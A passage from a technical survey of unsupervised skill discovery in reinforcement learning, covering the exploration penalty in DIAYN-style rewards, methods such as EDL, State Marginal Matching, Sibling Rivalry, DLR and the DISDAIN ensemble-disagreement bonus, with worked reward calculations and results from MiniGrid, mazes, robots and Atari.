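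Confident guessing does not abolish the penalty, but it changes which skills pay it. Suppose the discriminator gives label 3 a probability of 0.99 throughout an unvisited room, and the other nine labels share the rest. Skill 3 earns 2.29 nats when it enters, while any other skill earns −4.50. If all ten skills are equally likely to enter, the average is −3.82 nats. No other set of guesses qᵢ can bring this average above zero, because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

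(1/N) Σᵢ log(N qᵢ) ≤ log[(1/N) Σᵢ N qᵢ] = log 1 = 0

When every skill is equally likely to reach a new state by chance, the average reward there is 0 only if the discriminator assigns every skill equal probability. Any other guess makes the average negative, so the derivation's value of 0 is the highest possible average for that state, and a real discriminator will usually produce a lower one.

In practice some skills are more likely than others to enter a given room. A skill that usually stops beside a door is the most likely to go through it, and the discriminator may well assign the states on the other side to that skill too. The skill is then not penalised for entering, but it gains almost nothing, because its reward beside the door was already close to log N.

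The derivation compares a new state with the best familiar ones, but many familiar states give lower rewards. If all ten skills visit a state equally often, the reward there is 0, the same as in a new state where the discriminator assigns equal probability to every skill. A skill responsible for only 1% of the visits to a state receives −2.30 nats there, so it would get a higher reward in such a new state. This is consistent with the experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues in which the skills left a shared hallway for a room where they could separate.

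This also suggests that the penalty matters most later in training. At the start, all the skills visit the same states, so familiar states give little reward and the agent loses little by leaving them. The penalty grows as the skills separate, which usually happens within the area that random actions can reach, as it did in the maze experiments.

The reward for a new state cannot exceed log N, however the discriminator extrapolates, so skills that already receive that much have nothing to gain from exploring. A new state gives a reward of log N on the first visit only if the discriminator already assigns it to the right skill. Otherwise the reward is lower, a penalty that Strouse and colleagues expect "in the absence of perfect generalization". The size of the penalty is less certain because it depends on the type of network, whether the discriminator receives coordinates or images, and which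 skill enters the new state. The figure of 0 is a reasonable reference point, but not a prediction for every skill.

### A comparison in MiniGrid, 2025

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared DIAYN with other ways of encouraging exploration. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the 7-by-7 area around it and earns a reward only for completing a task. Every agent trained with PPO, either alone or with one of four added rewards:

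- State Count pays more for states the agent has seldom visited.
- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) pays for results that the agent's own model predicts badly.
- Max Entropy pays for random actions.
- DIAYN pays the skill reward, here with 10 skills.

The researchers trained each method for 40 million frames, or steps of interaction, and averaged the results over five runs. They trained DIAYN for 25 million frames with the skill reward alone and 15 million with the task reward alone, because adding the two rewards together had worked badly. One would expect this failure from Yang and colleagues' argument, although Kayal and colleagues describe it only as an imbalance between the two rewards.

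The experiments used four environments. Empty is a single room, and FourRooms has four connected rooms with a random start and goal. In RedBlueDoors the agent has to open two doors in the right order, and in DoorKey it has to find a key, unlock a door and then reach the goal. The table gives the average number of frames before the agent first completed the task, in runs where it received each tile as a short numerical code. For DIAYN, the average covers only the phase with the skill reward.

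| Environment | PPO alone | State Count | Max Entropy | ICM | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 15,500 | 18,400 | 16,800 | 8,900 | 12,700 |
| RedBlueDoors | 13,100 | 13,200 | 9,400 | 37,700 | 19,200 |
| FourRooms | 25,200 | 15,500 | 2,479,400 | 89,400 | 2,100 |
| DoorKey | 1,242,300 | 496,500 | 594,600 | 1,089,300 | never |

DoorKey is the best test of exploration because it is the only one of the four environments that plain PPO did not solve within a few tens of thousands of frames. Plain PPO receives no reward until it first reaches the goal, so until then it has almost nothing to learn from and acts more or less at random. It still reached the goal after 1.24 million frames on average. DIAYN did not reach it in any of its five runs, even with 25 million frames, about twenty times as many. In the mazes, agents trained on the skill reward reached no further than an untrained policy,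 and in DoorKey they did worse than an agent with almost no training signal.

DIAYN was the fastest method in FourRooms, but luck is a likelier explanation than the one Kayal and colleagues suggest, that skills may help where an environment consists of similar compartments. They list 16 copies of the agent running in parallel and 128 frames per round of data collection. If each copy collects 128 frames, the first update to the policy comes after 2,048 frames. DIAYN first reached the goal after 2,089 frames on average, so its skills had barely begun to train.

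DIAYN did worse when the agent received images instead of codes. On a smaller, 8-by-8 version of DoorKey, plain PPO first reached the goal after about 31,000 frames. The figure for DIAYN was 32 million, but this average counts a run that never succeeded as 40 million. The same average would result if one run reached the goal after about 17,600 frames and the other four never did. No run reached the goal a second time during that phase, and none reached it in the later phase with the task reward.

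The coverage results are less one-sided. With coded observations, DIAYN agents in their later phase had visited more grid positions and seen more distinct views than agents using any other method in DoorKey, FourRooms and RedBlueDoors. Kayal and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that tiles with distinctive codes, such as doors and keys, attract DIAYN because they make skills easy to tell apart. But the skill reward was no longer active in that phase, so it is hard to say how much of the coverage it produced. DIAYN's coverage was poor in Empty, where most views look alike, and with image observations. Maps of where the agents spent their time show that DIAYN often favoured corners or other easily recognised areas, while State Count spread its visits most evenly.

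Kayal and colleagues hypothesise that the difference in reward between known and new states explains these results, and cite *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* in support. They did not measure the skill reward in new states or test a DIAYN agent without the penalty. They also mention other possible causes. Ten labels may be too few for so many states, which would favour skills that hardly move. The agent's narrow view makes different places look the same, and the layout changes between episodes in every environment except Empty, so a discriminator that works from single views has little information to use. DIAYN was the only skill discovery method in the study, and Kayal and colleagues limit their conclusion about it to MiniGrid.

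## 2020 onward: exploring first and learning skills afterwards

Campos and colleagues followed their derivation with Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), a method in which the skills don't determine which states are explored. EDL gathers states first, divides them among the skills, and then trains a policy to carry the skills out. It maximises the same mutual information as the older methods. In small mazes, its skills spread over the whole space, as long as another algorithm or the researchers had already supplied the states.

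### Three stages

In VIC and DIAYN, the policy chooses the states that train the discriminator, and the discriminator sets the policy's reward. EDL breaks this loop by fixing the distribution of states, p(s), before any skill exists:

1. **Explore.** A separate procedure supplies samples from p(s). If nobody knows which states will matter later, a sensible choice is a uniform distribution over all reachable states.
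2. **Discover.** A neural network divides these states into N regions, one for each skill.
3. **Learn.** A policy learns to reach the region that belongs to its label, with a reward that no longer changes.

The network in the second stage is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its encoder turns a state into a vector and replaces the vector with the nearest of N stored ones, called codes. Its decoder reconstructs the state from the code alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error and pulls the codes and the encoder's outputs towards each other. The result is much like clustering. With four codes and states spread evenly over a square room, each code would cover about a quarter of the room, and the decoder would reconstruct every state in a quarter as a point near that quarter's middle.

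The reward comes from the forward form of the mutual information, E[log p(s|z)] − E[log p(s)]. Older methods estimated both terms from the policy's own visits. Once p(s) is fixed, EDL treats the second term as a constant and drops it. The decoder, q(s|z), approximates the first, which leaves

r(s,z) = log q(s|z)

The decoder models each region as a bell curve around a centre μ_z, so the reward is −‖s − μ_z‖²/2σ² plus a constant. With σ = 1 and ignoring the constant, the reward is 0 at the centre, −2 at two units away and −8 at four. Because the decoder has finished training, a state gets the same reward on the first visit as on the thousandth. An unfamiliar state two units from the centre therefore gets a higher reward than a familiar one four units away.

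Dropping the second term is exact only if the finished skills together visit states in the proportions given by p(s). In practice each skill becomes a policy for reaching one place, and the agent passes through other states on its way there, so the proportions won't quite match.

Fixing the regions also addresses the reward ceiling, because a skill whose region lies in the far corner earns its best reward only there. EDL therefore removes both suspected causes of poor coverage: the penalty for new states and the lack of any gain from leaving familiar ones. Because it removes both at once, we can't tell from its success which one limited the older methods.

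### State Marginal Matching

For the first stage, Campos and colleagues used State Marginal Matching (SMM), the algorithm introduced in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. The user picks a target distribution p*(s), and the policy learns to make its own share of visits to each state, ρ_π(s), match it. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two gives the reward

r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s)

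Suppose the target is uniform over 100 cells. In a cell where the agent spends 5% of its time, the reward is ln 0.01 − ln 0.05, or −1.6 nats. In a cell where it spends 0.1% of its time, the reward is 2.3 nats. Unlike the skill reward, this reward is therefore higher in cells the agent visits less often.

Estimating ρ_π(s) with a learned density model again gives the policy a target that shifts during training. The policy heads for states with low estimated density, the model updates, and those states stop being rare. In a small grid world, this made the policy and the model alternate between the left and right halves. Fictitious play, a method from game theory, addresses this by having each side respond to the average of the other's past behaviour. The density model trains on states from all earlier policies, and the finished explorer picks one of those policies at random for each episode.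 An agent that used only the last policy might cover only half the grid.

SMM also worked on robots. After a million steps, a simulated arm with a block on a table reached a state entropy at least as high with SMM as with the other exploration methods. When the arm had to find hidden goals, SMM had a success rate 20% above the next best method. However, the target distribution in these tests gave little weight to states where the block had fallen off the table and favoured states with the arm close to the block, so the designers had already given the agent some information about where to look. On a real three-fingered hand, a policy trained with SMM for about nine hours learned to turn a knob through a wider range of angles than one trained with soft actor-critic.

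### Sibling Rivalry

EDL's reward is based on straight-line distance, so it ignores walls. If a skill's centre lies just behind a wall, the policy can increase its reward by pressing up against the wall and then get stuck, because the way round leads through states with lower reward. Campos and colleagues dealt with such local optima by training the skills with Sibling Rivalry, a technique introduced in *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019).

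Sibling Rivalry runs the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal g. Each run then treats the other's final state as an anti-goal, ḡ, a place to avoid. A run that ends within a small distance of the goal earns 1. Any other run earns

r = min[0, −d(s,g) + d(s,ḡ)]

where d is distance and s is the run's final state. Say the first run stops against the wall, 2 units from the goal. If the second run stops at the same spot, it earns −2. If it goes elsewhere and ends 3 units from the goal but 4 units from the first run, it earns min(0, 1), which is 0. Under the plain distance reward it would have earned −3 and learned to go back to the wall.

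The algorithm usually leaves the closer run out of the policy update, since that run shows where the trap is. It keeps the closer run if it reached the goal or if the two runs ended within a chosen distance of each other. Trott and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional maze, with five training runs per method. PPO found the goal in all five runs with Sibling Rivalry and in none with the plain distance reward. Rewarding the agent for curiosity, using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, worked in one run out of five.

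Sibling Rivalry needs a known goal state for each skill, which EDL's second stage provides. It helps the policy reach that state, but it can't add a room that is missing from the state distribution p(s).

### Results in the mazes

In the 5-by-5 square maze, Campos and colleagues ran all three stages without outside help. SMM explored the maze, and EDL's skills then spread across it, including the right-hand side, which the older methods had not reached.

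EDL's skills depended much less on the starting point in the corridor, where moving the start had completely changed the older methods' skills. This is expected because the second stage uses only p(s), which stays the same when the start moves if the agent can still reach every part of the corridor in time.

In the first stage, the user can also choose a p(s) that covers only the states of interest, as demonstrated in a tree-shaped maze. EDL then divides its skills among those states. The user can't choose the states this way when the discriminator is trained on the agent's own visits.

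EDL could not complete the 10-by-10 maze by itself because SMM failed to explore beyond the narrow passages. Campos and colleagues replaced SMM with an oracle that draws states evenly from the whole maze, which an agent cannot do on its own. With these states, EDL learned skills that covered the maze. SMM probably failed because a high reward in an unvisited room has no effect on training until some run gets there, and a narrow passage makes that unlikely. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021), which presents a rival method, also gave EDL an oracle in its comparisons, citing SMM's trouble with bottlenecks.

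The oracle result shows that the maze wasn't too hard for the policy to cross, since skills could reach distant rooms once they were rewarded for going there. But it doesn't show an agent finding those rooms. EDL stops the skill reward from discouraging exploration and leaves exploration to another algorithm, which succeeded in the easy maze and failed in the hard one. This separation also means that if p(s) is fixed before training, a skill that reaches the edge of the known area can't be a starting point for exploring further unless someone repeats the whole procedure with new data.

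### Minecraft and simulated robots

Nieto, Creus and Giro-i-Nieto, one of whom co-wrote the EDL paper, applied the method to Minecraft, a video game with a large three-dimensional world. In *Unsupervised Skill-Discovery and Skill-Learning in Minecraft* (2021), they wrote that nobody had clearly solved uniform exploration in complex 3D environments, so they collected states with random policies in bounded maps that posed little exploration challenge. *PixelEDL* (2021) also extends EDL to images, and describes the original as tested only in toy mazes.

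Images caused a different problem for EDL because its reward depends on distance between states, and two views of identical hills can come from opposite ends of a map. Nieto and colleagues switched to the reverse form and gave the agent a reward of 1 whenever the encoder assigned its current view to the right skill, and 0 otherwise. They started with a flat map of nine regions that differed only in their floor. With one version of the encoder, the agent learned six of ten skills properly there, while the other four had regions scattered over the map.

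On a realistic map, skills based on images alone failed. One skill was assigned views from all over the map, so the agent could collect its reward almost anywhere. Adding the agent's coordinates to the network's input made the skills' regions compact, and at least six of ten skills were good enough for a higher-level controller to use. So even after exploration is done, learning skills requires a description of the state in which nearby places look alike and distant ones don't.

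*Choreographer* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) got much further on simulated robots. Its agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. A VQ-VAE divides the model's internal states among a set of codes, one for each skill, and the skill policies then train on the model's predictions without acting in the environment. Each policy is rewarded for approaching the state its code represents and for passing through varied states on the way. A VQ-VAE with many codes tends to leave some unused, so Choreographer moves idle codes to parts of the data that the others represent poorly.

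The main test used two million steps of data from an agent that had explored by random network distillation (RND), which rewards reaching states where one network poorly predicts the output of a second, random network. After pre-training on this data, Choreographer adapted to new tasks with a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. It had the best overall score, far above DIAYN and well above RND itself. The comparison with RND is more informative because Choreographer used data that RND had gathered, so the gain came from the model and skills it built on that data. The gap to DIAYN could be due as much to the world model as to separate exploration. DIAYN still performed poorly in a further test from camera images, where the competing methods also used a world model.

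Choreographer can also explore and learn skills at the same time, with a separate exploration policy adding to the data store. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested how often the finished skills reached hidden targets without further training. On one simulated arm, Choreographer and random actions both found the target in every run. DIAYN's skills were less reliable than random actions there, much as they had been in MiniGrid's DoorKey. On another arm, Choreographer found the most targets, followed by random actions. Mazzaglia and colleagues list Choreographer's dependence on the supplied data as a limitation.

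Some researchers use that dependence to control which skills the agent learns. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) steers skills towards states that experts visited. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) keeps EDL's stages but uses human preferences to guide exploration towards states people care about.

### Skill rewards and sparse task rewards

Separating the stages matters even more when the agent also has a task that gives reward only on success. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues showed that an agent with a skill reward of weight β added to its task reward loses β log N as soon as it leaves a familiar state for an unseen one.

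They state that training then works against exploration for a "sufficiently large" β. Any positive β is enough as long as the task reward doesn't change, but the size matters once the agent has a chance of succeeding. Suppose there are three labels, so the skill reward has a ceiling of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, per step, and success takes twenty steps through unseen states and pays 1 at the end. If the discriminator guesses evenly in unseen states, the successful run earns 22β less skill reward than staying at the ceiling. When β is above about 0.045, the agent is therefore better off never solving the task, at least until the discriminator has learned to recognise those twenty states.

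A second conflict, unrelated to new states, is that a robot arm can earn the full skill reward by reaching for three different wrong places.

Yang and colleagues tested the combined reward on a simulated arm that had to close a drawer. The three skills followed visibly different paths but did not reliably close the drawer. Policies trained without the skill reward closed it and still took different paths. Either conflict could have caused this result, and the plotted paths don't show which one did.

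*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) resolves the conflict by maximising the diversity of a set of policies while requiring each to achieve at least a fraction α of the best possible task value. With α at 0.9, policies may differ only in ways that reduce that value by no more than a tenth. This constraint rules out useless variety, but the agent still has to find out how to do the task well.

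### Discover, Learn and Reinforce

Yang and colleagues also want variety only among successful attempts, and they take the successful states from people. Their method, Discover, Learn and Reinforce (DLR), uses human demonstrations where EDL uses an exploration algorithm:

1. An encoder sorts the states in the demonstrations of a task into three patterns.
2. A policy learns to imitate the demonstrations, with the pattern's label as an extra input.
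3. PPO improves the policy with the task reward alone, drawing a pattern at random for each attempt.

The third stage doesn't use the skill reward, so that reward can't discourage the robot from trying something new. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how strongly one pattern's successes can influence another, which helps keep the patterns from merging into whichever works best. The proof assumes that failed attempts separate the patterns, that the patterns rarely overlap after imitation, and that PPO stays close to the imitating policy. In the experiments, one robot learned to turn a book clockwise or anticlockwise before placing it in a rack. Another either lifted a cup out of the way or pushed it forward.

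DLR is meant to produce training data for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Yang and colleagues applied it to 90 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for transferring robot skills. They compared it with ordinary policies trained on the same demonstrations, again with imitation followed by PPO, but without labels. The average distance between trajectories was 26.4 for DLR and 10.5 for the ordinary policies.

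They then pre-trained two models, π₀ and OpenVLA, on roughly equal amounts of data from each source. They briefly trained the models further on human data, then tested them on four other sets of LIBERO tasks, which changed the layout, the objects or the goals, or combined tasks into longer ones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model and pre-training data | Layout | Objects | Goals | Long tasks | Average |
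|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, none | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| π₀, ordinary policies | 4.4 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| π₀, DLR | 6.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| OpenVLA, none | 1.6 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| OpenVLA, ordinary policies | 11.6 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| OpenVLA, DLR | 19.9 | 3.7 | 34.2 | 9.2 | 16.7 |

DLR's data gave better results in all eight comparisons, though some margins were small. For example, in 50 attempts at each of ten tasks with changed layouts, π₀ succeeded 30 times with DLR's data and 22 times in the comparison. Pre-training on DLR's data also gave better results than pre-training on data from the combined reward on all four sets of tasks.

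These numbers measure the value of learning several ways to do a task instead of one. They do not test exploration, because both kinds of policy began with successful demonstrations and did not have to find a solution themselves. DLR avoids the exploration penalty, but it would have nothing to sort in a task without human demonstrations.

Other recent work also starts from data produced by a capable agent. For its Minecraft experiments, *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) uses 500 episodes in which a pre-trained model collected two blocks of stone. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) points out that an agent learning from a fixed dataset can't correct itself by trial and error, so it depends entirely on the data's quality and coverage.

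*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reintroduces the kind of loop that EDL removed. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns skills while it plays. The choices it makes in pursuit of the task determine the experience from which it learns new skills, and those skills change what it can do next. But here the task gives the agent a reason to leave familiar states, which the skill reward alone does not.

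## 2021: rewarding disagreement among discriminators

Unlike EDL, Strouse and colleagues' method has the agent explore and learn skills at the same time. The agent receives the ordinary skill reward plus a bonus for reaching states where several discriminators disagree about which skill is running. The bonus, called DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward), roughly tripled the number of skills in a four-room grid world. It also raised the number in 52 of 57 Atari games, though usually by five skills or fewer.

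### Two kinds of uncertainty

The bonus relies on the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When two skills pass through the same hallway equally often, the uncertainty about which one is running there is aleatoric, because more data can't reduce it. The uncertainty about a room that no skill has entered yet is epistemic, and visits will reduce it.

The skill reward depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. With two skills and a probability of 0.5 for each, the reward is 0 in both the hallway and the new room. But to earn more in the hallway, the agent has to change its behaviour so that the skills separate, whereas in the new room one skill only has to keep going back. Strouse and colleagues therefore argue that the agent should get compensation only for epistemic uncertainty.

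They also explain the idea in terms of the gap between the variational lower bound and the true mutual information. Ordinary training reduces this gap only by improving the discriminator, and only in states the policy happens to visit. A bonus for visiting states with high epistemic uncertainty makes the policy collect the data the discriminator lacks.

### Deriving the bonus

To measure epistemic uncertainty, Strouse and colleagues treat the discriminator's parameters, Φ, as unknown and consider a probability distribution p(φ) over the settings that the data so far might support. Each time the agent reaches a state s, the algorithm can train the discriminator on the label z of the skill that produced the visit. The visit is valuable if that label would greatly reduce the uncertainty about Φ. The expected reduction is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, given the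 state.

Calculating it directly would require the entropy of a distribution over thousands or millions of network weights. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so the calculation can use the uncertainty about the label instead:

I(Z;Φ|s) = H(Z|s) − H(Z|s,Φ)

These entropies are easy to compute because there are only N labels. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues had used the same rearrangement in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) to choose which examples a classifier should learn from next. They looked for examples where each possible parameter setting gave a confident prediction but the predictions differed.

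The distribution p(φ) is still out of reach for a neural network, so Strouse and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. They train M discriminators, each from its own random starting weights, and give each one equal probability. The first term then becomes the entropy of the average prediction, and the second becomes the average entropy of the individual predictions:

r_D = H[(1/M) Σᵢ qᵢ(z|s)] − (1/M) Σᵢ H[qᵢ(z|s)]

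Averaging different predictions makes the result more even, which raises its entropy. The bonus is therefore positive when the members disagree and zero when they give identical predictions. It can't exceed ln M, which it reaches only if every member is certain of a different label.

With two ensemble members and two skills, the first member might predict (0.9, 0.1) in a certain state and the second (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats. The bonus is the difference, 0.37 nats. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.69 nats, so the bonus is 0.

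The next table adds two more cases. It shows the skill reward for an agent running skill 1, calculated from the discriminators' average prediction, as in Strouse and colleagues' work.

| State | First member | Second member | Skill reward, in nats | Bonus, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1's own corner, after many visits | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.68 | 0 |
| Hallway that both skills use, after many visits | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
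| New room where the members disagree | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.37 |
| New room where both members guess evenly | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The agent's total reward is the skill reward plus λ times the bonus, where λ is a weight the designer chooses. With λ = 10, the total reward in the new room in the third row is 3.7 nats, more than in skill 1's own corner. As the agent revisits the room, the members learn the correct label and agree, so the bonus shrinks while the skill reward grows. After many visits, the hallway gives no bonus even if the members' predictions remain uncertain, and the total reward still encourages the skills to separate.

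The bonus uses the whole predicted distribution over skills and ignores which skill is running, so every skill gets the same bonus in the same state. By contrast, once the discriminators attribute a state to one skill, the skill reward there can drop sharply for the others.

### When untrained discriminators agree

The last row of the table shows the method's weak point. If two members have not been trained on a room and both assign equal probability to every skill there, the agent gets no larger a bonus than in a shared hallway on which both have been trained thoroughly. The agent gets a bonus for reaching a new state only if the members' predictions differ there, so the bonus depends on how they extrapolate.

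Given the findings on extrapolation described earlier, the bonus could be large or close to 0 when the members are far from their training data. If every member gives all labels equal probability, as the image classifiers of Kang and colleagues tended to, the bonus is 0. If the members become confident, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the bonus is large when they choose different labels but close to 0 when they choose the same one.

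Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the formula itself measures conflict more than ignorance. With two labels and a large ensemble, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of one label and half of the other. If the members' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing, it gives only 0.28 bits. In their experiments with ten-member ensembles, disagreement was low overall even when the networks had trained on few images and predicted poorly. They also trained an ensemble on rectangles and then showed it other polygons. Disagreement rose, but so did the members' average entropy, so the formula counted part of the new uncertainty as aleatoric.

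Several later papers report ensembles that agree too readily:

- *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that disagreement shrank as each member grew larger, even far from the training data.
- *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks with independent starting weights converged to very similar predictions.
- *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, advises checking by experiment whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

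None of these papers tested skill discriminators, but they suggest the bonus will work better with some networks than others.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) had described one remedy before DISDAIN, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that training each ensemble member on a different sample of the data produces no uncertainty beyond what the data contain, so they added a random network to each member and never trained it. The trainable part can learn to cancel the random part where there are data, but elsewhere the members still differ.

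Strouse and colleagues relied only on random starting weights to make the discriminators differ, and trained them all on the same batches. This is almost guaranteed to work in a grid world where each discriminator is a table, because a table has separate entries for each cell. Two tables with different starting values keep disagreeing about a cell until the agent ends a run there. If both tables started with equal probabilities and trained on the same data, they would never disagree.

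Atari is a harder test because the discriminators work from images and generalise between them. Members with hidden layers never converged in practice, so Strouse and colleagues used 40 linear members that all read the same features from one large shared network. These members can still disagree about new screens, plausibly because training has not changed the weights attached to features that have never been active. Those weights still differ between members when a new screen activates the features. If so, the bonus would miss new screens that activate only familiar features.

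### Four Rooms

The grid world in the first experiment had four rooms and 104 cells. The agent always started in the top left corner and had 20 steps. At each step, it could move in one of four directions or stay put. It could reach every cell but one in that time, so it could learn at most 103 skills that ended in different cells. Strouse and colleagues gave it 128 labels so that the number of labels would not limit how many skills it could learn. The discriminator received only the final cell of each run, as in explicit VIC.

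They compared DISDAIN with three alternatives. The first used the skill reward alone. The second, the ensemble-only ablation, calculated the skill reward from the ensemble's average but added no bonus, to show how much the extra discriminators help by themselves. The third added a count bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of runs that have ended in the same cell. The DISDAIN and count bonuses both had a weight of 10, so the weighted count bonus was 10 for the first run to end in a cell and 1 for the hundredth.

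Agents trained on the skill reward alone never exceeded 30 effective skills and barely left the first room. Agents given either DISDAIN or the count bonus explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with about 90 in the best runs. Agents with an ensemble but no bonus did slightly better than those with a single discriminator, but far worse than those with a bonus. The first room had too few cells for each of the 128 skill labels to have its own, so agents could make more skills distinguishable by leaving the room. This matters to the later dispute over the objective.

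The learning curves show the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, so a typical run would probably look worse. Both bonuses made learning slower and less consistent. Strouse and colleagues attribute this to training an additional value function (a learned estimate of future reward) for the bonus. They kept it separate from the value function for the skill reward because they found the separation important for training.

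Maps of the DISDAIN bonus show that it was high everywhere at first, then formed a checkerboard as the agent spaced out the endpoints of its skills, and had almost disappeared by the end of training. A count bonus, by contrast, falls with every visit, whether or not the discriminator has learned anything, and never reaches zero. Counting still worked as well as measuring disagreement in Four Rooms.

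The effective number of skills is calculated from the discriminator's predictions, so Strouse and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use its skills to reach chosen cells. For each reachable cell, they picked the skill to which the discriminator gave the highest probability there, ran it once and checked whether the agent ended in that cell. Agents with a higher effective number of skills reached more of their target cells. The discriminator still selected the skill, but success depended on where the agent ended up.

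DeepMind (2022) published code for a smaller version of the experiment, with 24 cells and at most 23 distinguishable skills. With DISDAIN, the agent learns about 15 skills after 500,000 steps and about 21 after a million. Without the bonus it learns about 11, or about 12 if its reward comes from the ensemble average. A run takes about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, so this is the easiest DISDAIN result to check.

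### Atari

The larger experiment covered the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. The agent had 64 labels and saw only the screen. Each skill lasted 20 steps, and the agent could use many skills in a row within a single game. Strouse and colleagues ran each method three times on every game.

An agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so counting visits is of little use here, and the baseline for DISDAIN was random network distillation (RND). *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed this bonus as a simple way to recognise new observations. It rewards the agent for one network's error in predicting the output of a second, random network, and this error shrinks as screens become familiar. An agent trained with this bonus beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations.

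The table gives the number of games, out of 57, in which each method learned more effective skills than the skill reward alone.

| Method | Any gain | More than 5 extra skills | More than 10 extra skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Ensemble only | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| RND | 28 | 2 | 1 |

A method with no effect would come out ahead in about half the games by chance, as RND did. DISDAIN came out ahead in 52, which can't be luck, but in 34 of those it gained five skills or fewer, with 64 labels available. The ensemble-only agents gained more than five skills in nine games, so better discriminators may explain part of DISDAIN's advantage in some games, though not the largest gains.

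RND's failure is surprising because the count bonus worked well in Four Rooms, and both reward unfamiliar states. When Strouse and colleagues increased RND's weight, skill learning began to get worse once the bonus was about as large as the skill reward, so the best weight was close to zero. They suggest that RND suits fixed task rewards, whereas the skill reward keeps changing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the skill reward also changes in Four Rooms. RND may also have failed because it rewards any unfamiliar detail on the screen, while discriminators disagree only about details that might identify a skill. RND gathered useful data for Choreographer, where the skills were trained separately on that data, so the problem may be adding the two rewards together.

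#### Settings and cost

On Atari, DISDAIN multiplied its disagreement bonus by 180. With 64 labels, the skill reward is at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, so a disagreement of 0.023 nats added as much reward as a perfectly recognised skill. The bonus usually made up most of the reward early in training and shrank as the skills stabilised.

Strouse and colleagues chose the settings on six of the 57 games. They first tuned the basic algorithm without any bonus and used those settings for all methods. They then tuned the weight of each bonus and, for DISDAIN, the size of the ensemble. DISDAIN kept a clear advantage when they varied either its bonus weight or its ensemble size by more than a factor of ten.

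The experiments required a lot of computation. One run on one game took about four days, with 100 processors playing the game and one graphics processor training the networks. Strouse and colleagues estimate the total, including tuning, at 5.8 million processor hours and about 58,000 graphics processor hours, and call this a loose upper limit.

#### Clipping negative rewards

They also replaced every negative skill reward with 0, which they found generally helpful. This alone weakens the exploration penalty. In a new state where the discriminator is confident and wrong, the reward rises from, say, −4.64 bits to 0, though this is still below the maximum reward that a familiar state can give.

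An earlier version of the paper argued that clipping gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information. Strouse and colleagues withdrew that argument after Phil Bachman found an error in it, and now describe clipping as a heuristic. The argument holds for clipping the average reward, but they clip each reward separately. Suppose two skills always end in the same state, so the true mutual information is 0, and the discriminator predicts (0.9, 0.1) there. The rewards are 0.59 nats for skill 1 and −1.61 for skill 2, with an average of −0.51. Clipping the average gives 0, the true value. Clipping each reward first gives an average of 0.29, which is too high to be a lower bound.

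### Scores that do not come from the discriminator

The effective number of skills is a convenient score because it is the training objective in another form, but this also means it rises both when the skills become more distinct and when the discriminator gets better at recognising them. An ensemble has a built-in advantage on this score because the logarithm of an average probability is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The ensemble's average prediction therefore always scores at least as well as its members do on average. The ensemble-only comparison controls for this advantage, but it can't show whether the additional skills are useful or cover more of the game.

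Strouse and colleagues therefore added measures that do not use the discriminator. They let an agent switch between its skills at random and recorded its game score, which had played no part in training. An agent that switches at random plays badly, but it can score only if some of its skills do something that matters in the game. Agents trained with DISDAIN scored higher than agents trained with the skill reward alone.

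They measured coverage in a small group of games where the player moves a character around the screen. The emulator's memory contains the character's coordinates, so they could count the positions it visited. Over all of training, agents with DISDAIN visited more positions than agents without it. This comparison leaves out Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where every method soon reached the same number.

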